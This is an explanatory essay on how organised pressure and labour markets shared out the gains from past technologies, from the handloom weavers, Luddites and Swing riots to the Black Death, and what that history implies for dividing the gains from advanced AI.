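# How organised struggle shared out past economic gains, and what it implies for the gains from AI

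## What decides who gets the gains from a new technology

When a new machine or method lets an economy produce more with the same work, the extra income goes to workers as higher pay or shorter hours, to the owners of capital and land as profit and rent, or to buyers as lower prices. The split has varied widely. In the early decades of British industrialisation, output per worker rose while real wages (wages adjusted for changes in prices) barely changed. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period Engels' pause. In the United States, pay and output rose together for about 25 years after the Second World War.

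Historians and economists disagree about why workers shared in the gains from past technologies. Some credit the market, because growing firms compete for workers and bid up their pay. Others credit organised pressure, including strikes, unions, laws on hours and safety, and campaigns against slavery and for the right to vote. Advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the work that people do for pay, could make the world much richer, and this history is the main evidence on whether workers would get any of the gains without organised pressure.

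### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting a fight over the gains from AI rests on how earlier gains were shared. Workers and their allies forced mill owners to shorten the working day and stop hiring small children. Competition discouraged these changes, because an owner who moved first would have paid more than the rest. Enslaved people and their allies forced slaveholders as a class to give up people whose labour made them rich. Pay followed output where workers had won enough power to make it follow. The owners of AI systems have the same reason to keep the proceeds as the owners of power looms had, so on this argument the gains from AI will spread only if people organise for them again.

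In *The Real A.I. Fight Is About Who Gets the Gains*, the labour journalist Nolan imagines a company that AI enables to do the same work with half the workers in half the time. The company can fire half its staff and pass the savings to investors and executives, or it can retrain the people whose jobs have gone, cut everyone's hours at the same pay and share the profits. The technology is the same in both cases, and Nolan concludes that labour's power will decide which one happens. He concedes that unions will not keep AI out of their industries, but considers that the lesser battle. Jacobin's *Profits Are Soaring. Workers' Share of Income Is Sinking* (2026) applies the same reasoning to current statistics, attributing the fall in workers' share to decades of eroded worker power and arguing that only a revitalised labour movement will raise it.

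Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, argue against the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that any rise in total productivity ends up raising wages. In their account, wages rise only if the technology increases the demand for labour and workers have enough power to claim part of the gains, so organisation alone is not enough. Workers in early industrial Britain had too little power. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the state stopped workers from combining to bargain.

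The precedent supports the forecast only if struggle caused the sharing and the conditions that made struggle work still hold. Both are hard to establish. Acemoglu and Johnson place widely shared prosperity in Britain after about 1850, but they also date the spread of new kinds of work for people to about then, and legal unions and a wider franchise arrived over the following decades. These possible causes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The strongest evidence comes from comparing otherwise similar workers or places that differ in whether they won a union, a law or a vote.

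Early industrial history also casts doubt on the claim that workers share in gains only through organised struggle. Rioters attacked spinning machinery in 1779 but then stopped, because a growing trade soon absorbed the people the machines displaced. Many of them became handloom weavers, who were well paid from about 1780 to 1800 despite having no vote or right to bargain. Market forces later reversed this gain, and the weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. A defensible version of the argument is therefore that gains can reach workers without organisation but are insecure without it.

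A strike gives workers leverage when their employer cannot produce without them, and some people expect AI to end that leverage altogether. Judging that claim requires understanding what sets wages.

### How output can rise while wages fall

Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers, while marginal productivity is the output one more worker adds. The gap between them explains most of the puzzle, because an employer deciding whether to hire someone considers what that person will add and has no reason to consider the average.

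Suppose ten people in a warehouse move 1,000 boxes a day, and nine could move 920. Average output is 100 boxes and the tenth person adds 80, so competing employers will bid the daily wage up to the value of about 80 boxes. The owner then installs machines that let ten people move 2,000 boxes and nine move 1,950. Average output doubles to 200 boxes, but the tenth person now adds only 50, so the wage employers will offer falls to the value of about 50 boxes. The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, is the wage divided by average output, so it falls from 80% to 25%.

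Many economists use models in which wages must rise with productivity. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard equation linking output to capital and labour, the output an extra worker adds (marginal productivity) is always the same fraction of average output per worker. If that fraction is two thirds, workers get two thirds of output however good the machines become. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that nothing guarantees this link in a real economy, and that automation, which gives machines work that people did, widens the gap between marginal and average productivity.

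Automation can still raise wages. If cheaper goods sell in large enough quantities, the automating industry may hire more people for the tasks it has not automated. Other industries may also expand as customers spend what they have saved. The size of these effects depends largely on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Even if wages rise, Acemoglu and Johnson expect labour's share of income to fall. New kinds of work for people help workers more, because they raise both wages and labour's share.

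The economist David Ricardo publicly changed his mind about machinery. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* retracting that view, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all of labour's work, "there would be no demand for labor."

### The wage as a bargain

Competition among employers is one way to set a wage. Very often, though, employer and worker would both lose by parting, and the wage then depends on who would lose more. The labour-law scholar Estlund, in *Losing Leverage*, ties workers' power to how easily they could find a comparable job and how much their departure would cost the employer. Bargaining theory, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, turns the idea into a formula:

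**wage = outside option + bargaining weight × (output − employer's fallback − outside option)**

A worker's outside option is what they could live on without this job, from another job, savings or public benefits. The employer's fallback is what it would still earn if its present workers stopped working, for example by using replacements or machines. The bargaining surplus is what is left of output after subtracting both, and it is the amount the two sides can bargain over. The bargaining weight is the fraction of the surplus the worker gets.

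In a simple example, a worker's output is worth $150 a day, the employer's fallback is $50, the worker's outside option is $60, and the worker's bargaining weight is one half. The surplus is 150 − 50 − 60 = $40, so the worker gets $60 plus half of $40, which is $80, and the employer keeps $70. Now AI raises output to $200, but it can also do much of the job without the worker, so the employer's fallback rises to $130. The surplus shrinks to $10, the wage falls to $65, and the employer keeps $135.

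| Case | Output | Fallback | Outside option | Surplus | Wage | Wage as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 150 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 53% |
| AI helps the worker but cannot replace them | 200 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 105 | 53% |
| AI helps the worker and can largely replace them | 200 | 130 | 60 | 10 | 65 | 33% |

If the worker's outside option and bargaining weight stay the same, the wage changes by that weight times the difference between the rise in output and the rise in the employer's fallback. Here the weight is half, output rises by 50 and the fallback rises by 80, so the wage falls by 15. If the fallback is above 140, no surplus remains and the employer does better without the worker.

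The employer in the third row has replaced nobody. Estlund calls this the replacement-threat effect: a realistic option to replace workers weakens them even when the employer doesn't use it, much as the possibility of a union can push a non-union firm to pay more. The threat can come from machines, outsourcing, moving the plant, or the right American employers have had since 1938 to replace strikers permanently. Estlund presents the link between these options and workers' shrinking power as a plausible hypothesis and does not test it statistically.

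The formula describes one worker facing one employer, with a fixed outside option. If many firms adopt the same AI at once, the other jobs a worker might take pay less too. If the outside option in the third row falls from 60 to 40, the wage falls again, to 55.

### Which term each kind of pressure moves

A strike works by lowering the employer's fallback, which is what it would earn without the strikers. In the pre-AI example, if strikers can keep out substitutes so that the employer would earn 10 during a stoppage instead of the 50 it had counted on, the wage settles at 100. Machine-breaking was a cruder attempt to lower the same fallback by destroying the machines that could replace workers.

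Union rights raise workers' bargaining weight. Increasing it from one half to three quarters lifts the original 80 to 90. Collective bargaining, in which workers negotiate as a group, also makes a strike more likely to hold, so a union raises both the weight and the fallback. But Acemoglu and Johnson note that technology for monitoring workers may shift bargaining power to firms.

Public benefits raise the outside option. Increasing it from 60 to 80 in the original example also gives a wage of 90. But workers keep a universal dividend whether or not they have a job, so it affects the wage mainly by letting them hold out longer, and much of its value comes as income on top of the wage.

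Once AI has raised the employer's fallback to 130, a higher bargaining weight alone cannot return the wage to 80. Even a weight of one, which gives the worker the whole surplus, brings the wage only to 70. At the old weight, the fallback would have to be cut to 100 to restore a wage of 80. Claims on profits or ownership could instead give workers part of the 135 that the employer keeps.

The main episodes, from the 1790s on, differ in the same way:

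| Dates | Episode | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 1790s–1840s | Engels' pause in Britain; Parliament bans workers' combinations in 1799 and repeals the ban in 1824 | The law holds the bargaining weight down |
| 1807–1888 | Abolition, from Britain's ban on the slave trade to emancipation in Brazil | Outside option: the legal right to leave |
| 1811–1816 | Luddites break textile machinery in England | Fallback |
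| 1832–1948 | Britain widens the franchise and builds a welfare state | Outside option, and the laws behind the weight |
| 1833–1938 | Protective laws, from Britain's Factory Act to the US Fair Labor Standards Act | Hours and ages leave the bargain; employers lose children as cheap substitutes |
| 1871–1937 | Britain legalises unions; the United States protects collective bargaining; sit-down strikers occupy General Motors plants | Weight and fallback |
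| 1950–1960 | American car workers and dockers accept new machinery in return for pay and security | A agreed claim on rising output |
| 1976–1982 | Swedish unions propose worker-owned funds; Alaska begins paying residents an oil dividend | The owners' share, and the outside option |
| 2023–2026 | Hollywood writers and actors strike, partly over AI; the US labour share reaches record lows | Fallback |

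### Where the division stands in 2026

Employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total that people and firms earn from production, in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which takes the figure from Commerce Department data, reports that the share is on course to fall below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929. Real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% that quarter, and profits rose $206 billion from the previous quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

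The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a preliminary estimate that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It raised the figure to 2.4% in its revised release of 8 December, *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Real hourly compensation grew 0.7% over the same four quarters, so an hour's pay bought slightly more than a year before, but the labour share fell. This was a milder outcome than in the worked example, where the wage itself dropped.

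The bureau's own labour share covers nonfarm business, so it differs from the 49.6%. It was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, gives 66.2% for the end of 1960.

Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, objects that wages and salaries are only one component of national income and so a poor guide to who benefits from growth. This is partly right, since a worker may also own shares or a business. But the objection applies less to the 49.6% figure, which already counts benefits, and the labour share is still the right measure of what people get from selling their work.

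Neither the labour-share figure nor the productivity figure isolates the effect of AI. Labour's share fell in the 2000s and again after the pandemic (Liberty Street Economics, *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, 2026). Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

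Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers and that some evidence showed it adding jobs. He expected the division of its benefits to depend partly on competition, workers' bargaining power and whether AI replaces or assists people, according to IANS's *US* (2026). Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no one knows" how far the benefits would spread.

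## What happened to wages before workers could organise

A new technology can raise pay without a union, a law or a vote if it makes employers want more workers. Firms then outbid one another, and each better offer gives others in the trade a better alternative to their current job, which pushes up their wages too. Competition for workers made British cotton weavers well off and then stopped supporting their pay, all within about forty years.

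Handloom weavers made cloth at home or in small workshops. In 1806 a weaver earned about 240 pence (one pound) a week, twice the pay of a cotton factory worker. By 1820 the weaver earned 99 pence and the factory worker 124. Prices did not fall enough to make up for this, so weavers' real earnings more than halved. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

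These figures are uncertain because weavers were paid by the piece, so their income varied with effort. Witnesses also had a reason to exaggerate, since the committee met in response to weavers' petitions for help. But Acemoglu and Johnson point out that observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same collapse. Weekly earnings may understate the fall, because weavers worked longer as piece rates dropped. By some accounts they worked four days a week in the 1790s, and six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s.

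Cotton was the most inventive industry in Britain and one of the fastest growing, rising from about 1% of national output in the early 1780s to 7% or 8% by 1811–13. Yet average weekly pay for its weavers and factory workers together fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 108 in 1820.

### Why the weavers did not leave

The number of handloom weavers in Britain kept growing while their pay collapsed. It rose from about 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and stayed near that peak until 1831.

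Most weavers could not find better work. Cotton factories added only about 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Lancashire, where a large share of the weavers lived, had no other booming industry. Factory owners also informally agreed not to hire people who had quit another employer in the district, while the law forbade workers to organise.

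Some weavers could have moved to factory jobs but refused. The historian David Landes attributed the slow decline of the trade to men who would not give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. E. P. Thompson described entering the mill as a fall in status, from a man who set his own hours to a "hand". This reluctance and the shortage of factory jobs probably both kept weavers in the trade, but the job counts suggest that the shortage mattered more. Weavers left in large numbers once factory work had expanded, and by 1850 only 40,000 remained.

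The initial cause of the fall in pay is less clear. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a 2026 summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, attributes it to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820. The timing fits the later years better than the earlier ones. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton were already dropping soon after 1800, and in 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms, compared with 212,000 handloom weavers. In the first decade of the century, a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom weaver. It reached an advantage of about seven to one in the mid-1820s.

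Easy entry to the trade probably caused much of the early fall in weavers' pay. Anyone could learn plain weaving quickly and set up with little money, so high pay drew in newcomers, who pushed the rate down. No guild or union limited their number. The power loom then removed any chance that pay would recover.

### How spinning machines enriched weavers and ruined spinners

The weavers owed their good years to the mechanisation of spinning. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut that to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and by about 1795 powered versions needed 300. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand, so merchants competed for weavers. Allen, in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, also describes demand for weavers soaring as factory spinning expanded in the 1780s.

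This is the strongest evidence that rising demand can share out gains. The new machines made the weavers' work more valuable but could not do it for them. In the bargaining formula, the value of a weaver's output rose but the employer's fallback did not.

The people who had done the spinning fared much worse. Families who took up the loom soon found work in the growing trade, but Schneider shows in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that most of the women did not, contrary to the usual account. He estimates that around 1770 hand spinning of wool, cotton and flax employed about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, nearly all of them women. In 1851 the factory jobs created directly by the new spinning machines employed less than 1% of the population, and men and boys held more than half of them.

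Britain kept no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider compared written surveys of the same places at different dates. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found work for women almost everywhere. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief surveyed parishes across the country. Among the places that appear in both surveys, more than 40% reported spinning around 1770 and none did in 1834. By then, half had little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth had only seasonal work.

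The parish replies cannot show how many women lost their livelihood for good, and some surely found other work. But the replies rule out a quick and painless adjustment. Schneider adds that the case is unusual, because few occupations have employed so many people and because output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

### Ricardo and the two conditions for shared gains

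David Ricardo formed his first view of machinery during the weavers' good years. In 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to him that machines could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo replied that no new machine "entirely supersedes the use of the labor of man".

Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and joined its committee on the poor laws, which heard extensive evidence of people who could not live on their wages. Weavers' protests were then at their height. That August, troops attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. His chapter retracting his earlier view appeared in 1821.

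Acemoglu and Johnson infer that these events changed Ricardo's mind, since he had already considered Barton's argument and rejected it. This is plausible, but no document confirms it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues think Ricardo changed his mind less than the chapter suggests. They believe he still expected higher productivity to increase saving, which would eventually increase the demand for labour.

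Acemoglu and Johnson draw on this history to argue that shared gains depend on two conditions, rising demand for labour and enough power for workers to claim a part.

Mechanised spinning raised demand for workers because weaving, a related trade, still needed people. The power loom had no such effect because spinning already ran on machines, and clothing was too small a part of household budgets for cheaper cloth to free much spending for other industries. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry created new tasks in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work, while unions and the vote gave workers more power.

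The evidence for the demand condition is stronger than the evidence for the power condition. Weavers prospered for about twenty years without collective power. They lacked both demand and power when their pay collapsed, and later Victorian workers had both, so we cannot separate the two effects in either period. Coal mining comes closer to a test. The industry expanded rapidly in the early nineteenth century, but a miner's money wage was the same in 1822 as in 1800. Growing demand may not have been enough to raise wages for workers without power, though rapid population growth and the use of low-paid women and children could also explain why wages did not rise.

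### Did workers as a whole fall behind?

Cotton was never more than a small part of the British economy in these years, so other workers could have gained while the weavers lost. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argued that wages lagged behind output across the economy. On the estimates he used, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12%. He estimated that labour's share of national income fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860, while the rate of profit roughly doubled. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising 123% compared with 90%.

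The economist Carl Benedikt Frey made these numbers central to his 2019 book on automation, and Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) suggested that the same broad description fits recent decades in the United States.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) repeated the comparison with newer, better estimates of British output. It found that output per worker rose 15.9% between 1770 and 1820, while real earnings rose 11.6%. Earnings lagged, but the slow growth of both is more striking. Crafts's labour share starts at Allen's figure of 55.8% in 1800 and rises to 60.2% in 1860. Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but land rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. In his account, industrialists gained at the expense of landlords, and workers kept their share.

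Much of the disagreement comes from how each author adjusts wages for inflation. Some divide the money wage by a cost-of-living index, which tracks the prices of what workers buy, such as bread, rent and fuel. This gives the real wage in the ordinary sense. Others divide it by the GDP deflator, which tracks the prices of everything the country produces, including cotton cloth for export. This gives the real product wage, which measures what a worker costs in terms of the goods the economy makes.

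The two measures usually move together, but in early industrial Britain they diverged because exported manufactures became much cheaper while the cost of living did not fall as far. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by more than 40% between 1801 and 1840.

The labour share equals the real product wage divided by output per worker, so it should use the deflator. On Crafts's figures the real product wage rose 34.2% between 1800 and 1840 and output per worker rose 26.4%:

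**55.8% × 1.342 ÷ 1.264 = 59.2%**

With the cost-of-living index in place of the deflator, the same money wages rise only 16.3%, and the labour share comes out very differently:

**55.8% × 1.163 ÷ 1.264 = 51.3%**

Allen's own figure for 1840 is 49.0%, so the choice of price index accounts for most of the gap in that year. By 1860 the output series matters more. Allen's growth rates imply that output per worker rose about 69% between 1800 and 1860, whereas the newer series shows a 44% rise. If wages are the same, higher output per worker means a smaller share for labour.

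Allen had foreseen the objection about prices. He repeated his calculation in each year's prices, with no price index, and still found that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But that check relied on older estimates of national income, which the newer work has replaced.

His own later research is consistent with Crafts's. In *Class Structure and Inequality during the Industrial Revolution*, Allen (2017) used social tables, which are lists from the time that group households by rank and occupation and give their average incomes. He separated servants from their employers' households, estimated the earnings of women and children, and split each group's income into wages, profits and rents. In the published version of this work, the labour share is 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846, and 55.1% in 1867. Income inequality still rose and then fell over the period.

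The large fall in labour's share therefore looks doubtful, but slow growth in what a wage could buy is much better established. On Crafts's figures, real earnings rose by less than 5% between 1800 and 1830, even though labour's share held up. Part of the gain from cheaper cloth went to the people who bought it, many of them abroad, and a weaver's family spent far more on food than on cloth.

Crafts considers even this a fairly good result. Population growth rose from 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year over the next half century, and he estimates that in earlier times so many extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

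### The optimists

Two other sets of estimates show larger gains for workers. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that real wages rose 51% between 1815 and 1851, compared with 25% on Allen's index. Their money wage figures are similar, so almost all of the difference comes from their price data, much of it from the price of bread.

Clark suspected that recorded bread prices were low because bakers had debased the loaf, so he inferred the price of bread from the price of wheat. Allen used the recorded prices, arguing that the law fixed the loaf's weight and quality. He attributed cheap bread to better milling, stronger competition and a 1757 reform that stopped magistrates from setting bakers' mark-ups. He accepted several of Clark's other improvements, including his rents. Acemoglu and Johnson find Allen more convincing on bread because he has direct evidence on the loaf and Clark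 does not. Clark's index does not remove the pause completely. Even on his figures, real wages across the economy barely rose until well into the 1810s, and weavers' earnings still collapsed.

Most earlier wage series multiply the daily pay of casual labourers by an assumed 250 working days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) questioned these series in *Unreal wages?*. They instead collected 6,800 payments to English workers hired by the year between 1260 and 1850, and added an estimate for the food and lodging that came with the job. Measured this way, real annual incomes rose about 35% between 1780 and 1840. Labour's share fell from over 80% in the late sixteenth century to under 60% in early industrialisation, then recovered to about 65%.

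By their estimates, much of the extra income came from extra work. To reconcile yearly pay with daily pay, they infer that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Their method assumes that labourers could move freely between daily and yearly hiring, and that a standard basket of goods is a fair measure of board and lodging. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data to Allen's.

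| Estimate of labour's share of national income (%) | About 1800 | About 1850 | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, from national accounts | 55.8 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| Allen, from social tables | 56.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 |
| Crafts | 55.8 | 65.3 | 60.2 |
| Clark | 57.7 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 60 | about 65 | – |

Some of these starting points are assumptions. Crafts took his from Allen, and Humphries and Weisdorf set theirs at 60%. The direction of change is therefore more informative than the level. Only Allen's first series falls substantially.

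### The quarrel over AI

People now cite the revised figures in the debate about AI. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, a 2025 commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls the story of a fifty-year wait for higher wages contested at best. It blames war debt and bad harvests for some of the hardship. Its main argument, which draws on work like Crafts's, is that productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, so there was little new output for owners or workers to capture.

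That argument counts against forecasts that apply Allen's 46% and 12% directly to AI. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Crafts concludes that economists looking for a case of rapid labour-saving technology sharply reducing labour's share should look elsewhere. But if the gains were small, the period also gives optimists no reassurance about how an economy would divide large ones.

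The ITIF commentary also ignores the weavers and spinners, who lost out whatever happened to the national average. It credits Engels with a phrase that Allen coined. The commentary argues too that rival firms with the same machines had to cut prices, so no owner kept the extra profit for long. Competition in cotton did pass much of the gain to buyers, but cheaper cloth did not restore the weavers' incomes.

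Schneider and a co-author defend the comparison on different grounds. They argue that labour-replacing technology could now bring changes so large that perhaps no other period in history compares.

### Scarce workers after the Black Death

Technology changed the demand for labour during the Industrial Revolution, whereas the Black Death cut the supply. The plague reached England in 1348 and killed almost half the population but left the land and tools intact, so each surviving worker became far more valuable.

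Employers tried to stop pay from rising. Royal and parliamentary laws of 1349 and 1351 ordered that wages stay at their old level and obliged people to accept work. Wages rose anyway, and Humphries and Weisdorf find that labour's share of income rose markedly. For workers hired by the year, cash rose from less than a fifth of pay before the plague to almost half in the fifteenth century. Workers' gains were smaller than older estimates suggested, because people worked far fewer days than those estimates assumed. Even in the best years, an unskilled man's wage would barely have kept him and one other person in decent comfort.

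Scarcity did not have the same result everywhere. Lords in much of eastern Europe tightened serfdom, which bound peasants to the land and obliged them to work for its owner. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together. If land is plentiful, peasants can leave and farm for themselves, so landowners keep their income only if the state stops peasants from moving. Scarce labour gives employers a reason to pay more or to use force, and Domar recognised that politics determines which they do.

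In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner made a related case against explaining wages by population alone. Similar falls in population had led to freedom in the west and serfdom in the east, and he traced the difference to the strength of the peasants. Western villages had long experience of running their own affairs and resisting their lords, whereas villages east of the river Elbe were weaker. The comparison is loose, because much of the eastern tightening came a century or more after the plague. It still shows that competition for scarce workers raises pay only if workers can leave one employer for another. Many eastern lords managed to stop them leaving, which English lords had tried and failed to do.

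### What markets did without organised workers

Historians largely agree that British real wages rose steadily from the mid or late 1830s, though they disagree about the earlier decades. Parliament did not legalise unions until 1871, so the rise began a generation before workers had secure bargaining rights.

Allen's 2009 paper offers an explanation that doesn't involve unions or votes. Faster technical progress after 1800 increased the need for capital (machines, houses and city infrastructure). Capital was scarce, so it earned higher returns, and income shifted towards its owners. They saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing. Investment rose from about 6% of national output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity.

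Allen built these steps into a mathematical model of the economy and compared its results with the historical record. He set the model to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860, so its fit at those dates is not evidence for it. But it also reproduced the timing of the turn between those dates and the broad pattern up to 1913. When he removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to house and equip so many extra people.

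The model shows that saving and investment could have ended the pause without organised pressure. It cannot show that they did so alone, because it does not include unions or laws. It also reproduces a fall in labour's share that later estimates mostly do not find. This weakens its account of the losses more than its account of the recovery, because Crafts's figures also show income moving from landlords to capitalists, who saved a larger share of it.

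The recovery depended on capital and labour being hard to substitute for each other. In Allen's model, when labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms increase the capital they use per worker by only about 2%. New capital therefore required more workers, and employers had to compete for them as capital accumulated. If machines could easily replace workers, more investment would not necessarily raise wages.

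The evidence suggests that markets brought about the weavers' good years, higher English pay after the plague and probably much of the general rise in pay that began in the 1830s. But markets do not seem to have shared the profits of cotton, the industry that led the Industrial Revolution, with its workers. Cotton factory workers, who operated the new machines, saw little increase in real pay between about 1820 and 1850.

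## Breaking machines

Textile workers resisted falling pay. The law kept them from openly forming a union, and strikes were hard to keep up among people working in scattered cottages. But a few men could still break a machine at night. In 1952 the historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

Breaking machines lowers the employer's fallback. In the earlier worked example, cutting the fallback from $130 to $100 restored the wage to $80. If workers attack a loom only when the owner uses it to undercut them, and guards, repairs and lost days would then cost the owner $30 a day, the threat of attack makes the same cut. The wage returns to $80 and output stays at $200.

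If workers frightened the owner into giving up the machine, the wage would also return to $80, but output would fall back to $150. A credible threat can therefore give workers part of the gain from a machine, whereas removing the machine destroys that gain.

### The Luddites

The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811 and reached Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. The attackers signed their letters in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed.

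In the Midlands they were framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-worked frames. The knitters objected to hosiers (the merchants who supplied the work) who cut piece rates, hired people without an apprenticeship and used wide frames to make cheap stockings cut from a sheet of cloth. They did not object to the frame itself, which was more than two centuries old. Luddites broke the frames of these hosiers and spared those of employers who paid the customary rate, sometimes in the same workshop. They destroyed about 1,000 frames in the first year.

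E. P. Thompson judged this campaign a partial success. Most hosiers agreed to pay better rates, and wages rose by as much as two shillings a week. The knitters also asked Parliament to regulate the trade. The Commons passed a weakened bill in July 1812, but the Lords rejected it. The gains did not last, and knitters were notoriously poor by the 1840s.

The Yorkshire croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth, wanted to get rid of the gig mill and the shearing frame, which did their work with a fraction of the labour. In April 1812 they attacked Rawfolds Mill, where the owner had posted soldiers and armed workmen, and the defenders killed two of the attackers. Later that month croppers shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire a crowd burned down a power-loom factory at Westhoughton.

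The government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed districts, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. Breaking a stocking frame was already punishable by up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony, and in March 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime, despite Lord Byron's protest in the Lords. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813 for Horsfall's murder, the attack on Rawfolds and armed robbery.

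The croppers failed to stop the spread of gig mills in Yorkshire, which rose from five in 1806 to 72 by 1817, when about a third of the county's croppers had no work. Owners could also move, as John Heathcoat did when he took his lace business to Devon after Luddites smashed more than 50 machines at his Loughborough factory in 1816. The knitters had demanded something their employers could grant while still running the frames at a profit, but the croppers had no such demand to make because the new machines left the mills with little use for them.

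### The Swing riots

Farm labourers had more success in 1830. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand, provided up to half their winter income. A threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold if driven by horses and tenfold if driven by water, and women and boys could run it.

The riots began in Kent in late August. According to The Peel Web, a history site, gangs of twenty to fifty men had smashed about a hundred machines in the east of the county by the end of October. Unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. Farmers received threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing. The rioters often asked a farmer to destroy his own machine first, and broke it only if he refused. They also wanted higher wages in counties where the average was 8 shillings and 4 pence a week.

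Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

### Did the machines cause the riots?

Historians have also blamed a bad harvest, the poor laws, Irish migration and news of revolution in France. Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that the role of workers' fear of machinery in both the Luddite and Swing riots "has been greatly exaggerated".

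Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested this for the Swing riots. Nobody had kept a register of threshing machines, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm was for sale or lease. They found 549 advertisements covering 466 parishes, added machines listed in surveys of farming, and compared these data with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes.

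Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of those without. After adjusting for population density, occupations, distance from the first riot and other differences, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided machines, which would hide part of the effect, and some unmeasured factor may have encouraged both machines and riots. The two economists therefore used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers tended not to grow wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay, and fewer riots in 1830–32, although clay made no difference to unrest before 1830. Using only the differences in machine numbers that came from soil, the economists estimate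 that each machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

That figure is too large to take literally, because the advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of them. If about one machine in nine was advertised everywhere, the effect is roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still large. A second weakness is the assumption that soil affected riots only through machines. Wheat needs many hands at harvest and few in winter, so wheat parishes may have had more idle and angry labourers anyway. The economists calculated that this direct effect would have to account for about three quarters of the link between soil and riots before their result lost statistical significance. Machines probably caused much of the rioting, though this evidence is not enough to settle the argument about the Luddites.

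The link was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where a labourer who lost threshing work could more easily find another job. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, where labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. *Rage against the machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2018), a summary of the research, reports that the link was also weaker in parishes with more generous poor relief. These comparisons are less secure than the main result, but all suggest that people rioted more readily when their alternatives to threshing work were poor.

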